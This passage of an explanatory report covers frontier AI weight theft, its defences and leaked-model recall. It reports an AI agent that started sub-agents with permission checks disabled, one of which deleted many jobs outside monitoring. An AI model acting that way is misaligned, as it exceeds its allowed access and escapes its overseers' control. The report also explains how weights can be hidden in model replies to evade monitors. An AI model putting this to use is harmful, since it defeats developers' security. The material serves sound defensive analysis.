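But a large transfer stands out only if somebody is looking. RAND mentions that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of any model discussed so far, through a link that gave access to more than it should have.

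### How long would it take to smuggle the weights out?

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a theft would take if the developer monitors its traffic. In the paper's scenario, an intruder already controls a server that runs the model and can read the weights. The developer inspects everything that leaves the server and blocks anything that doesn't look like a normal reply, so the intruder opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the replies to them.

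Text can carry hidden data because a model often has several good choices for the next word, and the choice can stand for a 0 or a 1. An intruder could also spread the leak over many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

The number of days needed is

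**T = M / (c × E × N × s)**

where M is the size of the model, c is the compression factor, E is the traffic each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of the traffic that can carry hidden data. Here c = 16 means that the intruder has made the file 16 times smaller. (Brown and colleagues write the same thing as a fraction that multiplies M.) If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing the intruder on any given day, the chance that the intruder finishes unnoticed is

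**(1 − p)^T**

An intruder who can hide 5 gigabytes of outgoing data a day would need 200 days to steal a one-terabyte model. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent each day, the intruder has about a 13 per cent chance of finishing undetected (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Compressing the file sixteenfold first would shorten the theft to 12.5 days and raise that chance to about 88 per cent.

If a tenth of the traffic can carry hidden data, hiding five gigabytes a day would take about 1.7 million accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 33,000 accounts that each also receive one image a day.

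The result also depends heavily on p, the developer's daily chance of noticing the theft, which nobody knows. If p is 0.1 per cent, the value Brown and colleagues use, the intruder gets away with the uncompressed file 82 per cent of the time and hardly needs compression. If p is 10 per cent, the uncompressed theft is almost certain to fail, and even the compressed one succeeds only 27 per cent of the time. The SolarWinds attackers had 14 months, more than enough for a 200-day theft, but they didn't have to smuggle out terabytes under this kind of inspection.

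Brown and colleagues apply their formula to a model about the rumoured size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The table uses 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the traffic, the highest values they consider plausible.

| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Time for the full file | Time if compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years | 6 months |
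| Text and one image | 31 GB | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than the compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, because images take up far more space than text. Brown and colleagues suggest that a developer could generate images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send only text.

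### How small can the file get?

Developers already quantise their models, but only as far as the models still run well. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy can be useless on arrival as long as further training can repair it.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They divided the weights into short groups and replaced each group with the number of its closest match in a shared list of patterns. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After unpacking the file, they trained the damaged model on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had originally used.

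The original model stores each weight in 16 bits and scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The version compressed to 1.15 bits per weight scored 54.9 per cent after retraining. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. When they gave random weights the same training, the resulting model scored 25.6 per cent, about as well as guessing, so the compressed model's score didn't come from retraining alone.

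The recovered model was more damaged than its MMLU score suggests. On ordinary web text, it typically gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original did. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, also did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, so more might have helped, but Brown and colleagues did not test that.

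Their paper also mentions compression of 100-fold and more, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold, and found that the unpacked weights were still close to the originals on average. They did not retrain that model or test whether it could still answer questions. Small average errors may still ruin a model, and Qwen2-1.5B had already dropped to 48.4 per cent at 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold. The last column of the table above assumes 32-fold compression.

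Frontier models may also compress less, because the sixteenfold figure starts from 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3's weights are already in a four-bit format, and going from 4 bits to 1.15 would make them only about 3.5 times smaller. At that ratio, stealing the one-terabyte model in the example would take 57 days, with a 56 per cent chance of escaping detection. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, which would help the thief. Nobody has published a test of such compression on a frontier model, or on the long tasks with tools that make such models valuable.

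Developers could try to make their weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this raised the number of bits needed by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also considered having the developer keep rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days won't fit together, but they found that an intruder could line the pieces up again.

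### What the formula leaves out

The biggest simplification is the fixed daily chance of detection. In practice, an intruder who sends more data per day is probably easier to notice. If the daily risk rose in proportion to the amount sent, sending half as much each day would halve the daily risk but double the number of days, so the overall chance of getting caught would stay about the same. Sending the data more slowly would no longer help, but compressing it still would, because there would be less to send. In the worked example, the intruder would escape about 13 per cent of the time with the full file and 88 per cent with the compressed one, at almost any speed.

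Real detection could be better or worse than that. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) note in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that patient attackers can hide among the small differences in a model's normal output, unless the developer combines evidence from many replies. Compression could also expose the intruder, since it takes a lot of computing on a server that should only be answering customers.

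The formula also assumes that part of a model is worth much less than all of it, and that the weights can leave only through replies to customers. The second assumption is false for many of the routes RAND describes. An employee with a drive, or an intruder who finds a forgotten copy on a machine with an ordinary internet connection, could take a terabyte in a few hours without compressing it or hiding it in replies.

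## How well are frontier weights protected?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals from stealing their weights, but not a capable government that makes the theft a priority. Press accounts of outside reviews and Anthropic's own risk reports broadly agree on this. Security engineers know of much stronger defences, but some would slow research down and others need better chips than manufacturers now sell.

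### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five kinds of attacker. The last column below lists only some of the requirements for stopping each kind.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what that takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Prompt software updates, strong passwords, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted storage, security staff who watch for intruders |
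| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on those people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Protection for weights while they are in use, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, secure buildings, physical limits on outgoing data |

A security level describes the whole system, including its buildings, staff and suppliers, so one strong defence isn't enough for a high rating. If an attacker can try ten independent routes and each has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent.

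RAND also requires less certainty at SL5, the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 should be likely to stop the kind of attacker its level is meant for. A system meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it would stop most top-priority state operations. A stricter standard would be hard to test, because a company can hire people to imitate a criminal gang but not a thousand government specialists with secret methods.

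### Where the developers stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

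Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is fair, because an outsider can't easily tell how many employees can open the weights or whether a limit on outgoing traffic works. But Anthropic's own documents suggest much the same rating.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to protect its more capable models against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". It calls this standard ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer could qualify. Anthropic's stated aim therefore falls a little short of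 SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Excluded attackers may still face real obstacles, but the company doesn't promise that these will stop them.

The August 2026 risk report keeps the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and for states that use new chains of zero-day flaws. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It expects stopping them to get harder because it keeps adding computing from providers whose security varies, and because its models are improving faster than its defences. Its efforts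 to block distillation and check customers' identities also make theft more attractive, because they close off easier ways to benefit from the models.

The same report describes an accident that shows how an AI agent can become a new kind of insider. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, so staff learned of them only because the jobs had disappeared. Nobody reported any loss of weights, but an agent that only copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

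Other developers have published less precise statements:

- **Google DeepMind** uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for the industry, not a rating of Google's own security.
- **Meta** said in its 2025 framework that if a model reached its "critical" risk level, it would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
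- **xAI** said in 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

All three descriptions come from the companies themselves. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade for its safety practices as a whole, so the grade is weak evidence of how well it guards its weights.

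### Fewer copies, fewer people and a second approval

The cheapest defence is to reduce the number of copies and access points that need guarding. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. A developer can also keep a register of every copy, delete old training versions, and let researchers run experiments on a model through a program that never gives them the file.

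It can also require two people to approve any access to the weights. This helps much more if the group is small. The table below uses an invented 1 per cent chance that each employee works for a thief, independently of the others.

| Employees with access | Chance that at least one works for a thief | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

The first column of percentages gives the risk if any one employee can copy the weights, and the second gives the risk if two have to agree. Cutting the group to ten and requiring two approvals reduces the risk from 63 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller if a foreign intelligence service recruited several people on the same team, or if employees approved each other's requests without checking them.

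Anthropic lists ten controls in its February report, and a hypothetical break-in shows how they work together. An intruder sends an employee a link to a fake login page, but the employee logs in with a hardware key, a small device that works only on the real site. The intruder then tries malware, but the employee's computer runs only approved programs. Stealing an active login offers a better chance, but the most powerful cloud logins expire after an hour, and the systems that hold the weights reject unapproved devices and networks. Separate networks also make it harder to reach the weights from a less sensitive machine.

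An intruder who gets past these defenses still needs a second employee to approve access to the weights. Cloud rules prevent the intruder from copying the file to storage outside the company. Limits on outgoing traffic slow large transfers, and monitoring software checks for unusual activity throughout.

Someone with enough zero-day flaws could bypass many of these steps, for example by taking over the software that handles approvals. Anthropic excludes this kind of attack. The controls may also be less effective than they appear from the list. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls from its August report, without identifying which six.

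### Limits on outgoing traffic

If an intruder reaches the weights, a limit on outgoing traffic can still slow the theft. Over a connection that carries 250 kilobits per second, a one-terabyte file takes just over a year to send. The same connection carries about ten pages of text per second, or 900,000 a day, which is plenty for the staff of a research company.

It is far too little for a popular chatbot like the one in the earlier example, whose 33 million customers receive 330 million pages a day. A developer can therefore set a very tight limit for a model that only its researchers use, but a public model needs a bigger connection, and an intruder can try to hide the weights in the traffic.

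How the developer enforces the limit also matters. Anthropic restricts traffic at the network level, so an intruder who took control of the network equipment might be able to remove the restriction. A connection that physically cannot carry more data would still limit the intruder, but it would slow legitimate transfers just as much, including those to the hosting companies that run the model.

### Checking that a reply came from the model

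A developer that can't reduce its traffic can check whether the traffic is genuine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to check text for the smuggling scheme described earlier, in which an intruder hides pieces of the weights in the choice of words.

The check relies on the fact that a language model's "random" choices are not really random. Once the model has calculated the probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token using numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. In one common method, it picks the token *t* with the highest value of

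**log p(t) + g(t)**

where *p(t)* is the token's probability and *g(t)* is a number generated from the seed. Anyone with the same model, seed and preceding text should get the same token.

Say the next word could be "big" or "large", and the seed leads to "big". An intruder who needs "large" to send a hidden 1 has to override the software's choice. A separate, trusted server can later run the same calculation and detect the wrong word. It can process the finished reply all at once instead of generating it word by word, which typically gives it 3 to 10 times the throughput. The seed has to come from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, because an intruder who could choose the seed could use it to choose the words.

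Two honest servers don't always agree. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. The trusted server has to accept either token in such cases, so an intruder can hide data in the choice. If one token in 100 is a near tie between two options, the intruder can hide about one bit per 100 tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity for smuggling out weights, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

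The check would be a large improvement but would not be enough by itself. Half a per cent of 1,000 gigabytes is five gigabytes, the daily amount in the earlier smuggling example, where compression cut the time needed for the theft to 12.5 days. On a service with ten times the traffic, the intruder could smuggle out ten times as much data each day.

False alarms could also be a problem. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but the text gives 0.01 per cent. Per million honest items checked, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100. Even the higher rate could be workable if the developer looked for patterns over time instead of investigating each alarm.

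There are stronger ways to check a model's output. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, can show that a computer did a calculation correctly without the checker repeating it, but producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Checking the seeds is far more practical, and it also detects software faults, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt it. But it does nothing about weights that leave by other routes.

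### Keeping the weights encrypted while they run

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. At that point, someone who controls the machine can usually read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights in a part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't see into. It works roughly like this:

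1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The machine that will run the model sends the key server a signed description of its hardware and software. The signature depends on a secret built into the hardware, so an ordinary computer can't produce it.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the description with a list of approved hardware and software.
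4. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and encrypts sensitive data again before it leaves.

Encryption can lock the weights to approved hardware, much as a games console is meant to run only approved discs. A thief who copies the encrypted file from storage gets nothing useful. The method would be especially valuable at hosting companies, where the developer doesn't choose the staff or control the building.

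The hardware on sale is not yet secure enough to stop the most capable states from stealing weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the security of the computer's main processor. Manufacturers also don't promise to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the machine.

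In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The same data at the same memory location always produced the same encrypted output, and the resulting patterns let the team recover secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can forge the signed description in step 2, and the key server will then release the key to the weights. The team showed that it could undermine NVIDIA's protection in a similar way.

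The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. That rules out most remote hackers, but not a dishonest employee at a hosting company, one of the people confidential computing is supposed to stop. A developer that uses confidential computing therefore still needs guards and locked server racks.

Approved software is another weak point. An insider who can add programs to the approved list can add one that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless by itself, to get data out. They suggest allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked for such combinations, although this could make the system more complicated to run.

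A more ambitious idea is a sealed hardware module that holds the weights and lets out only the model's answers. RAND suggested this in 2024, by analogy with the tamper-resistant devices that banks use to store encryption keys. More than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth among the most important priorities for AI security. Even with a perfect module, developers would still need to check the model's answers for hidden data.

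### What SL5 would involve

The most detailed public plan for stopping top state operations is the SL5 Standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wrote it with advice from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and published it more widely in May. The group wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

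The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, a top-priority state operation with methods years ahead of public knowledge. It mainly concerns a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, and a rival state would have a strong reason to steal or sabotage the model.

The company would do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. It would keep the weights in even more isolated parts of this network, called weight enclaves. Each enclave would be in a single building, run only software that the company had tested and signed, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Researchers could work from other secure sites over encrypted links.

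Those sites would follow many of the rules for rooms where American officials handle top-secret intelligence. They would have entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding to block the radio signals that computers give off. Employees would go through one of five levels of vetting, and unescorted access to the most secure areas would require at least two people with the highest clearance.

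The network has no outside connection, so a company could not use it to run a public chatbot. The draft therefore protects a model the company keeps for internal use. If the company later sold access to the same model over the internet, it would need another way to protect the copies that served customers.

The financial cost is hard to estimate because it depends on how many sites and how much special hardware a company needs. Much of it would come early, because secure buildings and new chip features take years, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add them at short notice. But a company like Anthropic, which reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, could afford even an extra $1 billion.

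Slower research could be the greater drawback. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which normally means exchanging updates over a fast network every few seconds. Under the draft, any transfer above an enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but call this speculative. They also accept that the rule could make training across distant sites impossible.

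Bringing in outside data would be slow too, because the company would have to hold it in a separate area for automated checks and human review. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion training tokens would take one person about 70,000 years to read at 400 tokens a minute, so reviewers could check only samples. According to the draft, no current method reliably finds data that a skilled attacker has planted to corrupt a model.

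Some of these problems may be solvable, and a company could reserve the strictest rules for its best model. Isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access would all improve security but could slow the development of new models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen made the same basic point about speed.

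### What the law requires

No law in California or the EU requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff.

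The law requires companies to describe their security but lets them decide how strong it should be. A company could comply by promising modest protection and delivering it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies.

SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and quietly used it without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the law, even if it knew.

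The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. The July 2025 Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's requirement applies whether or not a developer signs.

Companies that sign the Code have to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The Code also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as a register of every place that stores them, strong encryption, and confidential computing where it is technically feasible. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. It has to send regulators a first report within five days of discovering a serious security breach involving a model, including theft of its weights. Unlike in California, this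 requirement applies even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign.

### Should governments help?

The main argument for government help is that companies can't obtain some defences themselves. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are targeting AI companies and how those groups operate, and can check job applicants against secret records. Governments can also threaten to retaliate against a state that steals weights. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority.

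Developers have made similar arguments. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had expected some safeguards for future models, such as those against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need government contracts or new laws.

Anthropic already offers a version of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. People can therefore use a capable model on a closed government network, but this doesn't show that a company could train its next frontier model on one, which is much harder.

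Governments have also lost secrets. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check records on more than 20 million people. A government vetting scheme for AI researchers would create more records of this kind. It could exclude many of the foreign researchers that American AI companies depend on. Officials with a role in guarding the weights might also gain influence over how companies use their models.

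Another objection is that rich companies could spend more themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". People who call for public money may also have a stake in it. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. They disclosed this, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers, but its recommendations could still bring Irregular more business.

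Competition strengthens the case for a legal requirement. In a hypothetical example, a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and better security would slow its research by 10 per cent for a year, setting it back 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 divided by 6). But the developer might reject security that would benefit the country as a whole, because its domestic competitors would gain on it if they did not slow down as well. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would remove much of that disadvantage.

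Such a rule need not come with large subsidies, because companies can pay for guards, secure buildings and better chips themselves. The case for government help is strongest for things they can't buy, such as secret intelligence, checks against government records and the threat of retaliation.

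## Why can a leaked model not be recalled?

To recall a leaked model, its developer would have to find and delete every copy. Suppose the developer has a 99 per cent chance of eliminating any given copy, independently of the others. Its chance of eliminating all of them would be 90 per cent with 10 copies, 37 per cent with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. The real odds are worse, because nobody has a list of the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" once released. The same is true of a leaked model once enough strangers have downloaded it.

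### How BitTorrent keeps a file available

BitTorrent, the system that spread LLaMA and NovelAI's image model, has no central server from which anyone could delete the file. It works like this:

1. The first person to share a model runs a program that divides the files into pieces and calculates a hash of each piece. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes.
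2. The program lists these hashes along with the names and sizes of the files. A hash of the whole list, called the info hash, identifies the torrent.
3. Someone who wants the model gives the info hash to their own program, which looks for other people sharing it. It can ask a tracker, which is a server that keeps a list of participants, or it can ask the participants' own computers, which can maintain such a list between them.
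4. The program collects different pieces from different people, checks each one against its hash and throws away any that don't match.
5. It passes on the pieces it already has, usually before its own download is complete.

This system works well for large models. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would split into about 46,500 pieces of 32 mebibytes each. No single participant has to stay online for the whole transfer, as long as somebody online has each piece.

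A website that lists torrents usually stores only the list of hashes or a link containing the info hash. Taking the website down makes the model harder to find but doesn't delete any copies. Closing the tracker doesn't delete them either, and the participants can move to another tracker and find each other under the same info hash, because the info hash isn't computed from the tracker's address.

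*LibreAGI* (박정환, 2026) describes an archive of the same name that relies on this. It is a members-only site where people share copies of open-weight models they think might disappear. On 30 November 2026 it listed 33 models, about 936 gigabytes in total, and 23 of them were versions with their refusals removed. The site publishes the full list of hashes for each model, so anyone could restart the sharing if the site closed. It accepts only openly licensed models already public on Hugging Face, which rules out stolen weights, but the same method would work for them.

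People also keep copies outside BitTorrent, on mirror sites, in private cloud storage, or on disks at home. An unplugged disk doesn't show up in any search, and its owner can share the model again years later. If they make the new torrent from the same files with the same settings, it will have the same info hash.

### Copies that no longer match the original

A hosting site can block a known file by calculating the hash of every upload and comparing it with a list of banned hashes. This catches exact copies, even renamed ones, but misses any file whose contents have changed at all. People change model files for many ordinary reasons. They quantise a model to fit it on their computer, fine-tune it for a particular job, merge it with another model, or convert it to a format their software can read. Someone trying to avoid detection could also change a single weight by an amount too small to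 affect the model's answers.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models without their safety training and used GPT-5 to sort the results. It found 12,360 relevant repositories, of which 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies, 547 held merges and 178 held datasets. Some of these repositories may contain identical weights. Most of the models were also ones that people could share openly, so a stolen model would probably have fewer derivatives on public sites. But its users would have the same reasons to compress it, and each compressed version would have a new hash.

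A developer can sometimes recognise a derivative of its model by comparing the weights of the two, but it has to find the derivative first. If the uploader has renamed the file and doesn't mention the original, the developer may have to download and test many models.

Sometimes a host removes one version of a model and leaves a similar one online. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same user still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the site, also with its refusals removed. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated the two differently. Their names are almost the same, so the company may have known about the second version and decided it was acceptable.

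### No way to switch it off

A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

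If someone had already stolen the weights, their copy would have kept running, even on a computer with no internet connection.

The developer can't repair a leaked copy either. If Anthropic finds that one of its models gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, it can correct the model for all its customers, but a stolen copy stays as it was. Locking the weights to approved hardware doesn't help once someone has a decrypted copy.

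### Five attempts to remove something

Companies have tried several times to take back a model or remove it from a popular site. The table also includes one source code leak, which shows how takedown notices work on a large scale.

| Case | What the company or host removed | What stayed available | How soon copies appeared elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Repositories on GitHub, including a network of 403 | The torrent | The torrent never went away |
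| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft's own downloads | Users' copies on GitHub and Hugging Face | Within hours |
| Civitai's models of real people, May 2025 | At least 50,000 models | More than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face | Within weeks |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | Microsoft's text-to-speech code and some weights | Users' copies of both | Within about a day |
| Claude Code's source code, March 2026 | About 8,100 GitHub repositories, many by mistake | Other copies and a rewritten version | Within hours |

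**LLaMA.** Users put the leaked weights on GitHub and Hugging Face soon after the torrent appeared, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta responded with takedown requests. On 20 March 2023, 17 days after the torrent, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a repository containing a script for downloading the weights from another server. Hundreds of users had made copies of the repository, known as forks. Meta said in the notice that most of the forks infringed in the same way, so GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories.

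GitHub had removed a convenient way to get the weights, but the weights were stored elsewhere. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page there to be removed, and invited the company and the page's owner to discuss it in public. None of this affected the torrent. In June, more than two months after the notice to GitHub, the two senators who wrote to Meta still described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

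**WizardLM-2** is a family of language models that Microsoft researchers released in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had also put the largest version online. Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but OctoAI kept it available as an "experimental" model under a different name.

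Microsoft had also announced a 70-billion-parameter version but hadn't yet uploaded it, and never released it. The withdrawal therefore worked only for the model that nobody outside Microsoft had downloaded.

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. The original repository disappeared on 4 September, and users made a backup the same day. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that people had used VibeVoice in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that the company had removed the text-to-speech code. Users also put the weights back on Hugging Face.

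The community version has since gained a feature that lets users fine-tune the model for a new voice, which Microsoft would not have wanted if voice cloning was its concern. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later mirror, combines the weights with the restored code so that the studio's software can download everything from one place.

The two Microsoft cases show how quickly people save a model, but not how well a determined owner could suppress the copies. Microsoft had released both models under permissive licences that let anyone share them, so Hugging Face had no obvious reason to take the copies down. A company whose weights had been stolen could expect more help from the large hosts.

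In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. People had used many of these models to make pornographic images of women without the women's consent. Civitai gave uploaders little time before removing the models, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many as they could. They had a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

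Researchers at the University of Zurich later counted at least 50,000 deleted models. 404 Media used their list to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). They had names like "LORA" and "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get its new address.

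That website also shows that Hugging Face could have done more. If the files still had their old hashes, the company could have found them automatically by comparing its own files with the researchers' list. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the archive was still there and the material was easy to find. Some models stay available because hosts leave them up, even though removing them is technically possible.

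On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage. The archive held nearly 2,000 files, and users had copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error. The leak didn't include the weights of any Claude model, so people who had the code still needed Anthropic's service to use Claude.

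In its takedown notice, Anthropic listed one repository and nearly 100 forks and said that most of the other forks also infringed, so GitHub removed about 8,100. These included many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose, and GitHub then reversed the mistaken removals. Ars Technica reported that Anthropic still faced an "extreme uphill battle" to limit the spread. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages, hoping to keep it available without risking a takedown.

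Source code is easier to spread than a frontier model's weights. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the file that exposed the code was 59.8 megabytes. Kimi K3 is about 26,000 times larger. A programmer can also read source code and write a new program that does the same thing. Nobody can do this with weights, because reading the numbers doesn't reveal how the model works. To make a different file with the same abilities, someone would have to alter the stolen weights or train another model on their outputs.

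### What removal can still achieve

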